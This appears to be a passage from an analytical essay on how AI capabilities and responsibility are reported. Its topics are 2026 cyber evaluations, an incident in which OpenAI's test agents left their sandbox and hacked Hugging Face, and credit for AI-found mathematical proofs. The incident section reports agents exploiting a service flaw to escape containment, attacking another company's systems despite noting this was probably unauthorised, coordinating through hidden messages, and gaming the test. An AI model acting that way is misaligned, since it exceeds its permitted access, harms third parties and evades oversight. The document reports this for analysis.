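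McDermott's test is a partial answer to this, because it lets people conclude that G0034 understands, as long as they don't assume it by choosing the name. But the recommendation to speak of what a system is "good for" has a drawback, because the phrase describes purposes that people already have. Someone testing a model for dangerous skills needs to know what an unknown future user could do with it, and that is hard to express without a word like "capability".

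Writers can keep the word and still name the people responsible. For example, "The company trained and released a model that can find flaws in software" attributes an ability to the model and two actions to the company, without committing anyone to a view about minds. This fully answers the objection about responsibility, although Bender and Inie would still dislike the implication that the model has a skill.

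### Excuse or burden

CSET describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed", and says people design only the simple structure of the network and the training algorithm. This account leaves out much that people decide, above all the training data, which determined whether abilities appeared at all in several of the experiments on induction heads and invented biographies. An engineer could easily use the account as an excuse, but CSET does not use it that way. It calls unexpected abilities "neither magical nor inexplicable" and treats limited foresight as a source of risk and a reason for more measurement.

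*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed argument that unpredictability creates an obligation. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument begins with what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Specific abilities can improve suddenly, and testers cannot try every task a general model might perform. Abilities can also grow after release, when users find better prompts, train the model further or connect it to tools such as a search engine. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. If dangerous abilities can emerge in these ways, rules that apply only to particular uses, such as policing, will come too late.

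They therefore propose duties at each stage:

1. During and right after training, developers test the model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it.
2. Outside experts examine it independently.
3. The results determine whether and how the developer may release it.
4. After release, the developer watches for new information and repeats the assessment if something significant turns up.

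They doubt that self-regulation would be enough, and discuss fines and a licence for releasing the most dangerous models, perhaps even for developing them. They compare this to the tests drugs must pass before companies may sell them. The comparison is apt because a drug company can't deduce all of a molecule's side effects from its structure either, so regulators require trials.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the dispute about sharp jumps, but their argument would hold even if every ability grew smoothly, as long as developers failed to look for some of them. That makes it stronger than a warning based on the most dramatic graphs. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives had described the original evidence for emergence as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", so a case for regulation that depended on that evidence would have been hard to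 defend.

The same paper also contains the best evidence that unpredictability can excuse developers. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues observe that it is much easier to hold a developer liable for a narrow model built to do something dangerous, such as designing toxic molecules, because the developer intended the harm or could at least foresee it. The developer of a general model that turns out to have the same ability can truthfully say that nobody meant it to. "It emerged" is therefore a defence where liability depends on intention or foresight, but not where it depends on whether the developer carried out the required tests.

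Companies have drawn a third conclusion from the same premise, that they must release models in order to understand them. Anderljung and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people are using it. The argument has some merit, and Birhane and Raji agree that a wide range of users is crucial for finding a model's flaws. But when ChatGPT produced racist and misogynist text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked users to help improve it. Birhane and Raji object that this is unpaid labour, much of which falls on the people whom the flaws hurt most, and say that builders should do more of it before release. In the companies' argument, unpredictability therefore justifies putting the burden of testing on the public.

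Whether a warning hides the builders depends largely on whether it says who must do what. In May 2023, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention that some signatories were building such systems, and it assigns them no action. It may still count against them, since they can hardly claim later that the danger never occurred to them. The FLI letter was more specific. It named the laboratories, told them to stop and asked for liability, so the objection that it hides the builders applies much more to its talk of digital minds than to its demands.

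Even a strict duty to test for the unexpected would leave out much of what worried Gebru and colleagues. Anderljung and colleagues limit their proposal to severe risks to public safety, and say that other measures should urgently address the harms of existing systems. No evaluation for dangerous abilities would reveal that a company had used artists' work without permission or underpaid the people who filter its data. Companies can foresee those harms. The AI Now Institute's *Large Scale AI Models* cites the FLI letter as evidence of the excitement and fear around such models, and argues that these reactions distract from the control that a few large firms have over them. Licensing could strengthen that control, because established companies can afford the tests more easily than new ones. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and suggest subsidies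 for smaller developers.

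## Cyberattack skills in the models of 2026 and how they were reported

Government testers now do some of what Anderljung and colleagues called for in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks advanced models for dangerous abilities before and after release, and on 1 December 2026 it reported a jump at least as steep as the one in GPT-3's arithmetic. AISI had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

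### The conditions of the test

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. This time it did not, and it asked security experts to review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself.

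Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not show that a model always succeeds. A model that solves the network 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. Sol's record also does not prove that it lacked the ability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

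AISI tested all three models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two stages separately by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

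The test is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can work their way through a well-built network once they have some access. It is much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside, and it is no evidence that they can avoid a security team.

Constantin's headline gives the time of the fastest run, which was about a third of the median time, but the article also reports the median and says near the top that the safeguards were off. Thesis9 criticises another comparison in the coverage, between the five hours the model needed to attack the network and the five months people had spent building it.

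### Whether the ability rose smoothly

Counting only complete break-ins can make steady improvement look like a jump. AISI has also published the number of steps completed in an earlier simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore completed half the attack on average but never finished it. Schaeffer and colleagues said a better metric would reveal early signs of this sort.

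However, the step counts did not rise evenly either. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten attempts, 96 of them in its three complete attacks. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the gain came from the complete attacks. With only ten attempts this could be chance, but it could also mean that a few hard steps hold models back and that a model which gets past them can usually do the rest.

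AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, also stalled after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. AISI cannot tell from the step counts whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or cannot keep a long task going.

The counts also depend on how much the testers spend. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and the models were still making progress at that limit.

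AISI also uses shorter exercises to track the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. This graded measure had been rising for more than a year before the spring models appeared, but its growth also sped up.

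The best graded comparison of the models in the December test comes from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. It gave them 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). That is a large improvement, but it looks quite different from a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

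Irregular had also identified Sol's weaknesses beforehand. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol could already attack widely used kinds of software but struggled with hardened targets and with tasks that required long periods of consistency. Zero Energy is a hardened target that takes many hours. Sol scored zero on it despite having considerable skill, and Astra needed to improve mainly where Sol was weak.

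Astra's skill could look complete or quite limited, depending on the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the model's score of 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark with 39 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but the training data may also have included published accounts of the older ones. Rogers and Luccioni had a similar worry about benchmark questions.

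AISI says that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", a change that does not show up in any of these counts. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulations before. The change resembles the GPT-3 multiplication example, in which the loss improved smoothly while the kind of answer the model preferred changed.

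AISI had step counts, task lengths and years of results, all pointing upwards, but could not predict from them when a model would solve a network like this one. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Wei's reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, that a smooth metric is valuable only if it predicts the jump, applies here.

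The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the models differ in training and possibly in size. In July OpenAI described an internal research model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it said that the two were comparable in scale, which suggests that size was not decisive.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Most readers learned of Anthropic's explanation through summaries, which differ significantly in their accounts of the model's security training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, and that its skills arose from training in coding,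 reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Stanley, in *The Zero-Day Machine*, writes that the model "was not specifically trained for cybersecurity" and that its abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements.

Saying that a model had no specific training for security is a much weaker claim than saying that its training included no security tasks, because the first is about the purpose of the training and the second is about its contents. If a company trained a model on a million exercises in repairing faulty programs, and some of the faults happened to be security holes, it could truthfully make the first claim but not the second. Google's defence of its Bengali claim had the same ambiguity, and researchers settled part of that dispute by searching PaLM's training data. For Mythos Preview, they would also need to see the problems and rewards used in post-training.

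Some evidence supports the account of general improvement. Anthropic's system card, its report on its own tests, describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, not only security benchmarks. GPT-5.5, from a different company, soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. If two companies' models gain similar hacking skills at about the same time, the cause is probably something both companies do, such as training heavily on code.

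But training heavily on code is itself a choice, and it is one of several that bear on the answer:

- Anthropic trained the model to write and understand programs. Someone who can find the flaw in a program in order to repair it has already done much of an attacker's work.
- It also trained the model to act autonomously. The Last Ones requires this as much as it requires knowledge of security, since a model that gives up or loses track after an hour cannot finish 32 steps.
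- Developers decide how carefully to check the exercises that earn rewards. uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, argues that a model trained on flawed exercises gets rewarded for discovering and exploiting the flaws, and so learns to think like an attacker. For Mythos Preview this is speculation, though OpenAI later found something similar in one of its own models.
- Some companies wanted models that could find vulnerabilities. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* says that the leading laboratories took this on deliberately, to stop their coding tools from producing insecure software at scale, and mentions OpenAI's Aardvark and Google DeepMind's Big Sleep.

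Red Sky Alliance's point is about the industry's products and doesn't show that Anthropic included security exercises in this model's training, but it does make the result less surprising. A company that sells a coding assistant has a commercial reason to want it to notice security flaws, and can expect a model that is much better at programming to also be better at hacking. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, the skill can be a foreseeable result of what the developers rewarded even if they didn't train it directly.

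Developers also decide how much of this skill users can access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before such models became widely available. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI offered vetted cyber defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI had delayed Astra a few days earlier because of its hacking abilities.

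Companies are more willing to explain good behaviour as the result of their own work. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from what went into its pretraining data to how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning. If those choices can make a model stay within its instructions, similar choices can presumably make it good at breaking into computers.

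### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking skills. The models escaped their isolated test environment, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which language model was behind it, as Willison recounts. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

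In *The System From Nowhere*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer Eryk Salvaggio collected three of the headlines that followed. The New York Times reported that OpenAI said its models "went rogue and attacked a digital library". Wired wrote that the models "escaped containment", and the Washington Post wrote that they "went rogue".

Salvaggio objects that such wording leaves out what OpenAI did. The company had removed the models' cybersecurity blocks and chosen to test them on a machine with "a live network connection". Salvaggio writes that OpenAI's developers "trained a model to find exploits and then acted surprised" when it found some. Salvaggio attributes this omission to a broader habit of describing AI systems as if they had no makers.

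The two companies' statements were less dramatic than the headlines. OpenAI's announcement (2026) did not use the word "rogue", although the New York Times headline attributes the idea to the company. OpenAI disclosed that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and that it had not run the filters that block dangerous activity in its products. It also described the models as "hyperfocused" and willing to go to "extreme lengths", which draws attention back to their character. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, blamed nobody, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

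Some of the coverage mentioned the safeguards. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names a model as the cause, but the article explains that such operations become easier when developers remove restrictions. Tarre's *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (2026) says in its second paragraph that the usual safeguards were off. Salvaggio quotes only headlines, and people who read the articles may have learned more.

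Both omissions that Salvaggio identifies also need qualification. OpenAI did remove safeguards, but so did AISI in its December test, and both did so because a hacking test with refusals switched on would measure how often a model refuses rather than what it can do. Removing the safeguards is reckless only if the test environment cannot contain the model. OpenAI said on 28 July that the environment gave the models no direct access to the internet. They could reach an internal service for installing software, which was itself connected to the internet, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. Salvaggio is right that OpenAI had left a connection in place, but the phrase suggests more direct access than the models had.

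OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, provides much better evidence for Salvaggio's general point. The company reported the following about its own decisions and oversights:

1. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and the training reinforced them.
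2. OpenAI had trained models to work in teams. It believes that this is why agents that were supposed to work alone began to leave messages for one another.
3. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may have no known solution. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed in their messages.
4. An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.
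5. OpenAI has a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. How dangerous a trained network is can therefore depend greatly on what its developers put around it, and readers can't learn this from a headline about what "the models" did.

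Still, the models' choice of target surprised OpenAI, a point that Salvaggio's summary misses. OpenAI wanted them to attack the software it had assigned to them, not another company, and it says they took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many kept going for days after they had the right answer, because they had read how the public version of the test was scored and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version would reject that answer. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

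OpenAI itself uses the language of emergence here. One heading reads "A message board emerges", and the company describes an "ecosystem" of agents that divided up work, traded help and sometimes got in each other's way. Flint Ashery and colleagues use the word in the same sense, for coordination that arises without a central authority. Later in the same document, OpenAI names a probable cause in the training, which shows that a developer can call behaviour emergent and still explain its own part in producing it.

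"Rogue" is harder to defend. It fits agents that noted they were exceeding their instructions and continued, but it also suggests that the models' disobedience explains the incident. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, both figures approximate, argues that they "do not make a rogue AI", and recommends separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. A headline could include both, as in "OpenAI turned off safeguards for a test, and its models hacked another company", which is only slightly longer than the headlines Salvaggio quotes.

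Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, lost control of security evaluations that summer. Their models also reached real systems, mostly by basic means, Martin (2026) reported in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This makes it less likely that the behaviour was specific to one model, and it supports Salvaggio's view that the carelessness was common to the industry. Any company running such a test now has good reason to expect its models to try to get out of the test environment.

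## The mathematical proofs of 2026 and who gets the credit

In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, has checked the results, so there is little doubt the ability is real. People disagree about who deserves the credit.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth, or whether a fluid's speed can become infinite within a finite time. OpenAI published the answer on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest spinning.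 The vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, writes the equations in the abstract form N(u) = f, where u is the motion of the fluid and f is the outside force. One starts with a smooth solution and adds a rapidly varying correction v, which requires a small extra force g:

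N(u + v) = f + g

If v is fairly large and g is tiny, one can repeat this with finer and finer corrections until the motion becomes infinite while the total force stays finite.

The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. A ripple with height a and frequency λ has a kth derivative of about aλᵏ. Suppose the extra forces have frequencies of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each with a height of 1/λ³. Their first and second derivatives have finite sums, but their third derivatives are all about 1, so the sum of those has no limit. The total force is therefore not smooth, even though each individual force is. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but their force was rough. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a smooth force was the remaining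 obstacle.

### What OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI's announcement credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", but it also describes what the company's researchers did:

1. They trained a new model and ran it as a system of agents that could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set the agents to work on all the open ones.
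3. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
4. They also set easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.
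6. They had another model, GPT-6 Astra, translate the proof into Lean.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

The researchers therefore did much of what the head of a research group does, such as choosing problems, assigning people and passing on promising ideas. But none of the listed steps supplied the missing argument. According to OpenAI, even the guidance in step 5 drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

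### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They released it on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. This was sooner than they had planned, because OpenAI had heard about their progress.

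Buckmaster says OpenAI took up forcing, the use of an outside force, after hearing about their work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he knew of almost nobody else using the approach and called the word "forced" "a bright red flag". He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them and got no answer, but he did not claim that the model had done so.

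OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes August, when the pair made their main advance.

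Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, but this similarity does not settle whether there was a leak. The Clay Institute's official problem has versions that allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI gave those versions to some of its agents, which could also read published papers. The agents could have got the idea of using such a force from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, without any leak. Only records of what the model trained on and what the agents read could show whether they did.

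The two sides also argued about a paper's authorship. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice pushed to have Alpöge, an employee of a rival company, removed as an author. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with forcing and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, a question OpenAI's proof had left open. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that specialists had expected their method to work. The method is to approximate numerically a solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao credits the two mathematicians by name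 and notes their "heavy AI usage".

### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. With finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line into itself. In infinitely many dimensions this can fail. For example, one operator moves every entry of an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. It maps no line into itself, but it does map the set of all lists beginning with zero into itself, which makes that set an invariant subspace.

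Mathematicians had asked since the 1930s whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, and a bounded operator never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

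Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with the model to improve the writing. The article gives much less detail about how people directed the search than OpenAI's announcement does.

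The proof also depends on earlier work, as the paper acknowledges. In October, OpenAI had published a result on hyperinvariant subspaces, which remain invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator without any of these can still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so the result did not answer the main question. Anthropic's model read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, while working on the problem. Its proof also builds an operator from blocks, but it links copies of the same block through small changes, while OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks separate.

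Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this for Anthropic's proof. It expanded the definitions and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, and not just the more general Banach spaces for which Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s. It also ran the proof through three separate checking programs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote an explanation of the construction for human readers.

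### Four ways to credit one proof

Accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof differed widely on who or what to credit. OpenAI's post on X, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduced, said that "a group of agents" had produced it. Howlett wrote that an AI start-up had solved the problem. The headline in Quanta Magazine credited AI, the line below it credited "mathematicians at OpenAI", and the article described agents working under their direction. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026), also called them its two great protagonists.

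These accounts are compatible because they describe different contributions. The agents found the final argument, OpenAI built and directed the agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy. But a reader who sees only one account will get a poor idea of how the proof came about. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names Buckmaster, Alpöge and even Jean Leray, who worked on the equations in 1934, but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

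The wording of credit also varies between results from the same company. In November Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), credits a person who had "the help of AI". Less than two weeks later, Claude was the sole author of the invariant subspace paper, which people had helped with. The division of work may really have differed between the two results, but readers cannot tell from a byline how much of the mathematics came from the model.

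The trade press made the model even more prominent. Kowal (2026) is headlined *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* ("Claude challenges mathematics"). Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports the researchers' checks and the debt to OpenAI, but presents the result as a possible example of AI finding ideas independently. "Independently" is fair if it means that no person supplied the new step, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the model started from nothing.

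### Should the model get the credit?

There is a good case for naming the model. By their own account, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped to present it. If they had signed the paper as its authors, they would have taken credit for an idea that was not theirs, and readers would have underestimated what the model could do. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a similar choice earlier in the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, he credited it in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes and titled the paper *Claude's Cycles*.

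Human mathematicians, too, usually cite their predecessors rather than list them as authors, however much they owe them. Leaving Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa off a list of authors would therefore not be an injustice peculiar to AI. Leaving them out of the story altogether would be worse, but it's easy to avoid. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised, from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. Anthropic said that Claude had found the argument, and also named the mathematicians whose results it had combined.

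Companies have a commercial reason to emphasize the model's role, since the model is their product. OpenAI says it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report its models' progress, so crediting "a group of agents" still benefits the company. Individual employees and the outside mathematicians who developed the method are the most likely to lose credit. Birhane and Raji's complaint about praise for a "mythically autonomous model" applies much more to OpenAI's short post than to its full announcement, which explains how people guided the agents.

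Credit also depends on what mathematicians value. Tao regards solving a famous problem as only "a proxy goal" for understanding, and thinks the chief value of such work lies in highlighting the main ideas. By that standard, a correct but unreadable proof is unfinished. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks rewriting AI-generated arguments that they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". People who turn such a proof into something others can learn from, as Badea did for Claude's operator, deserve more credit than they get in headlines about who solved the problem. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter on 11 September accusing AI companies of putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

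### A superhuman result with people responsible for it

The Navier–Stokes proof was superhuman in the narrow sense in which chess programs are. The agents took 88 hours to settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to settle for about 90 years. This does not make anyone at OpenAI less responsible for how the company obtained and released the proof. A model can find an argument that none of its makers thought of and still be the result of their decisions, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero was.

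The dispute shows this, because Buckmaster directed his questions about training data, timing and authorship at OpenAI, not at the agents. OpenAI's denial covers "the researchers and the agents", but the company vouches for both. Only the company can say what the model trained on, and only its staff could have decided to wait for Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish.

Those decisions matter more as the agents improve. Tao warned that a rumour about someone's work on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. A weaker system would not have posed this threat, because OpenAI could not have used it to act on the same rumour within a week.

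Readers also need authorship to know whom to ask about a proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an enormous Lean file without a conventional written argument, and Tao expects it will take some time to understand. But he noted that "we have a human author to communicate with". Readers of the invariant subspace paper can ask a version of Claude questions, but they have to ask Anthropic to correct the record or explain how the company produced the result.

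## The United Nations panel's definition of AI

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Like some headlines, this definition doesn't mention the designers, developers or companies that build AI.

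The panel has 40 members. Its two co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 open letter, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate. Its job is to describe the evidence without recommending policies. The members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks. The United Nations (2026) released it a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and expects a full version in 2027.

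### Four official definitions

The panel's wording resembles a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD revised the definition in 2023, and the European Union adapted the revised version for its AI Act in 2024. The main differences concern where a system's objectives come from and how the text describes autonomy, the ability to operate without human involvement.

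| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
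| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems work "with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The OECD explained in a blog post why it had dropped "human-defined". Some objectives are explicit, as when a developer programs them directly, but others are implicit in human-written rules or learned by the system. The OECD gives the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody explicitly programmed. It acquired them partly by imitating human writing and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

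This is a good reason to stop implying that developers write down every objective. However, "explicit or implicit" describes how objectives are expressed, so it does not replace "human-defined", which described who sets them. People wrote the text that ChatGPT imitates, and other people rated its answers. The OECD could have referred to objectives that people set explicitly or through their choice of data and feedback.

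Another argument for the broader wording is that it would make regulation harder for companies to avoid. Legislators use definitions of AI to determine which systems a law covers. If a law applied only to systems with human-defined objectives, a company could argue that its chatbot had learned its objectives and was therefore exempt.

The OECD changed the sentence about autonomy because readers might have taken "operate with varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. The change also removed the word "designed". EU legislators put it back in their own definition, so the definitions do not show a steady trend toward leaving out the builders.

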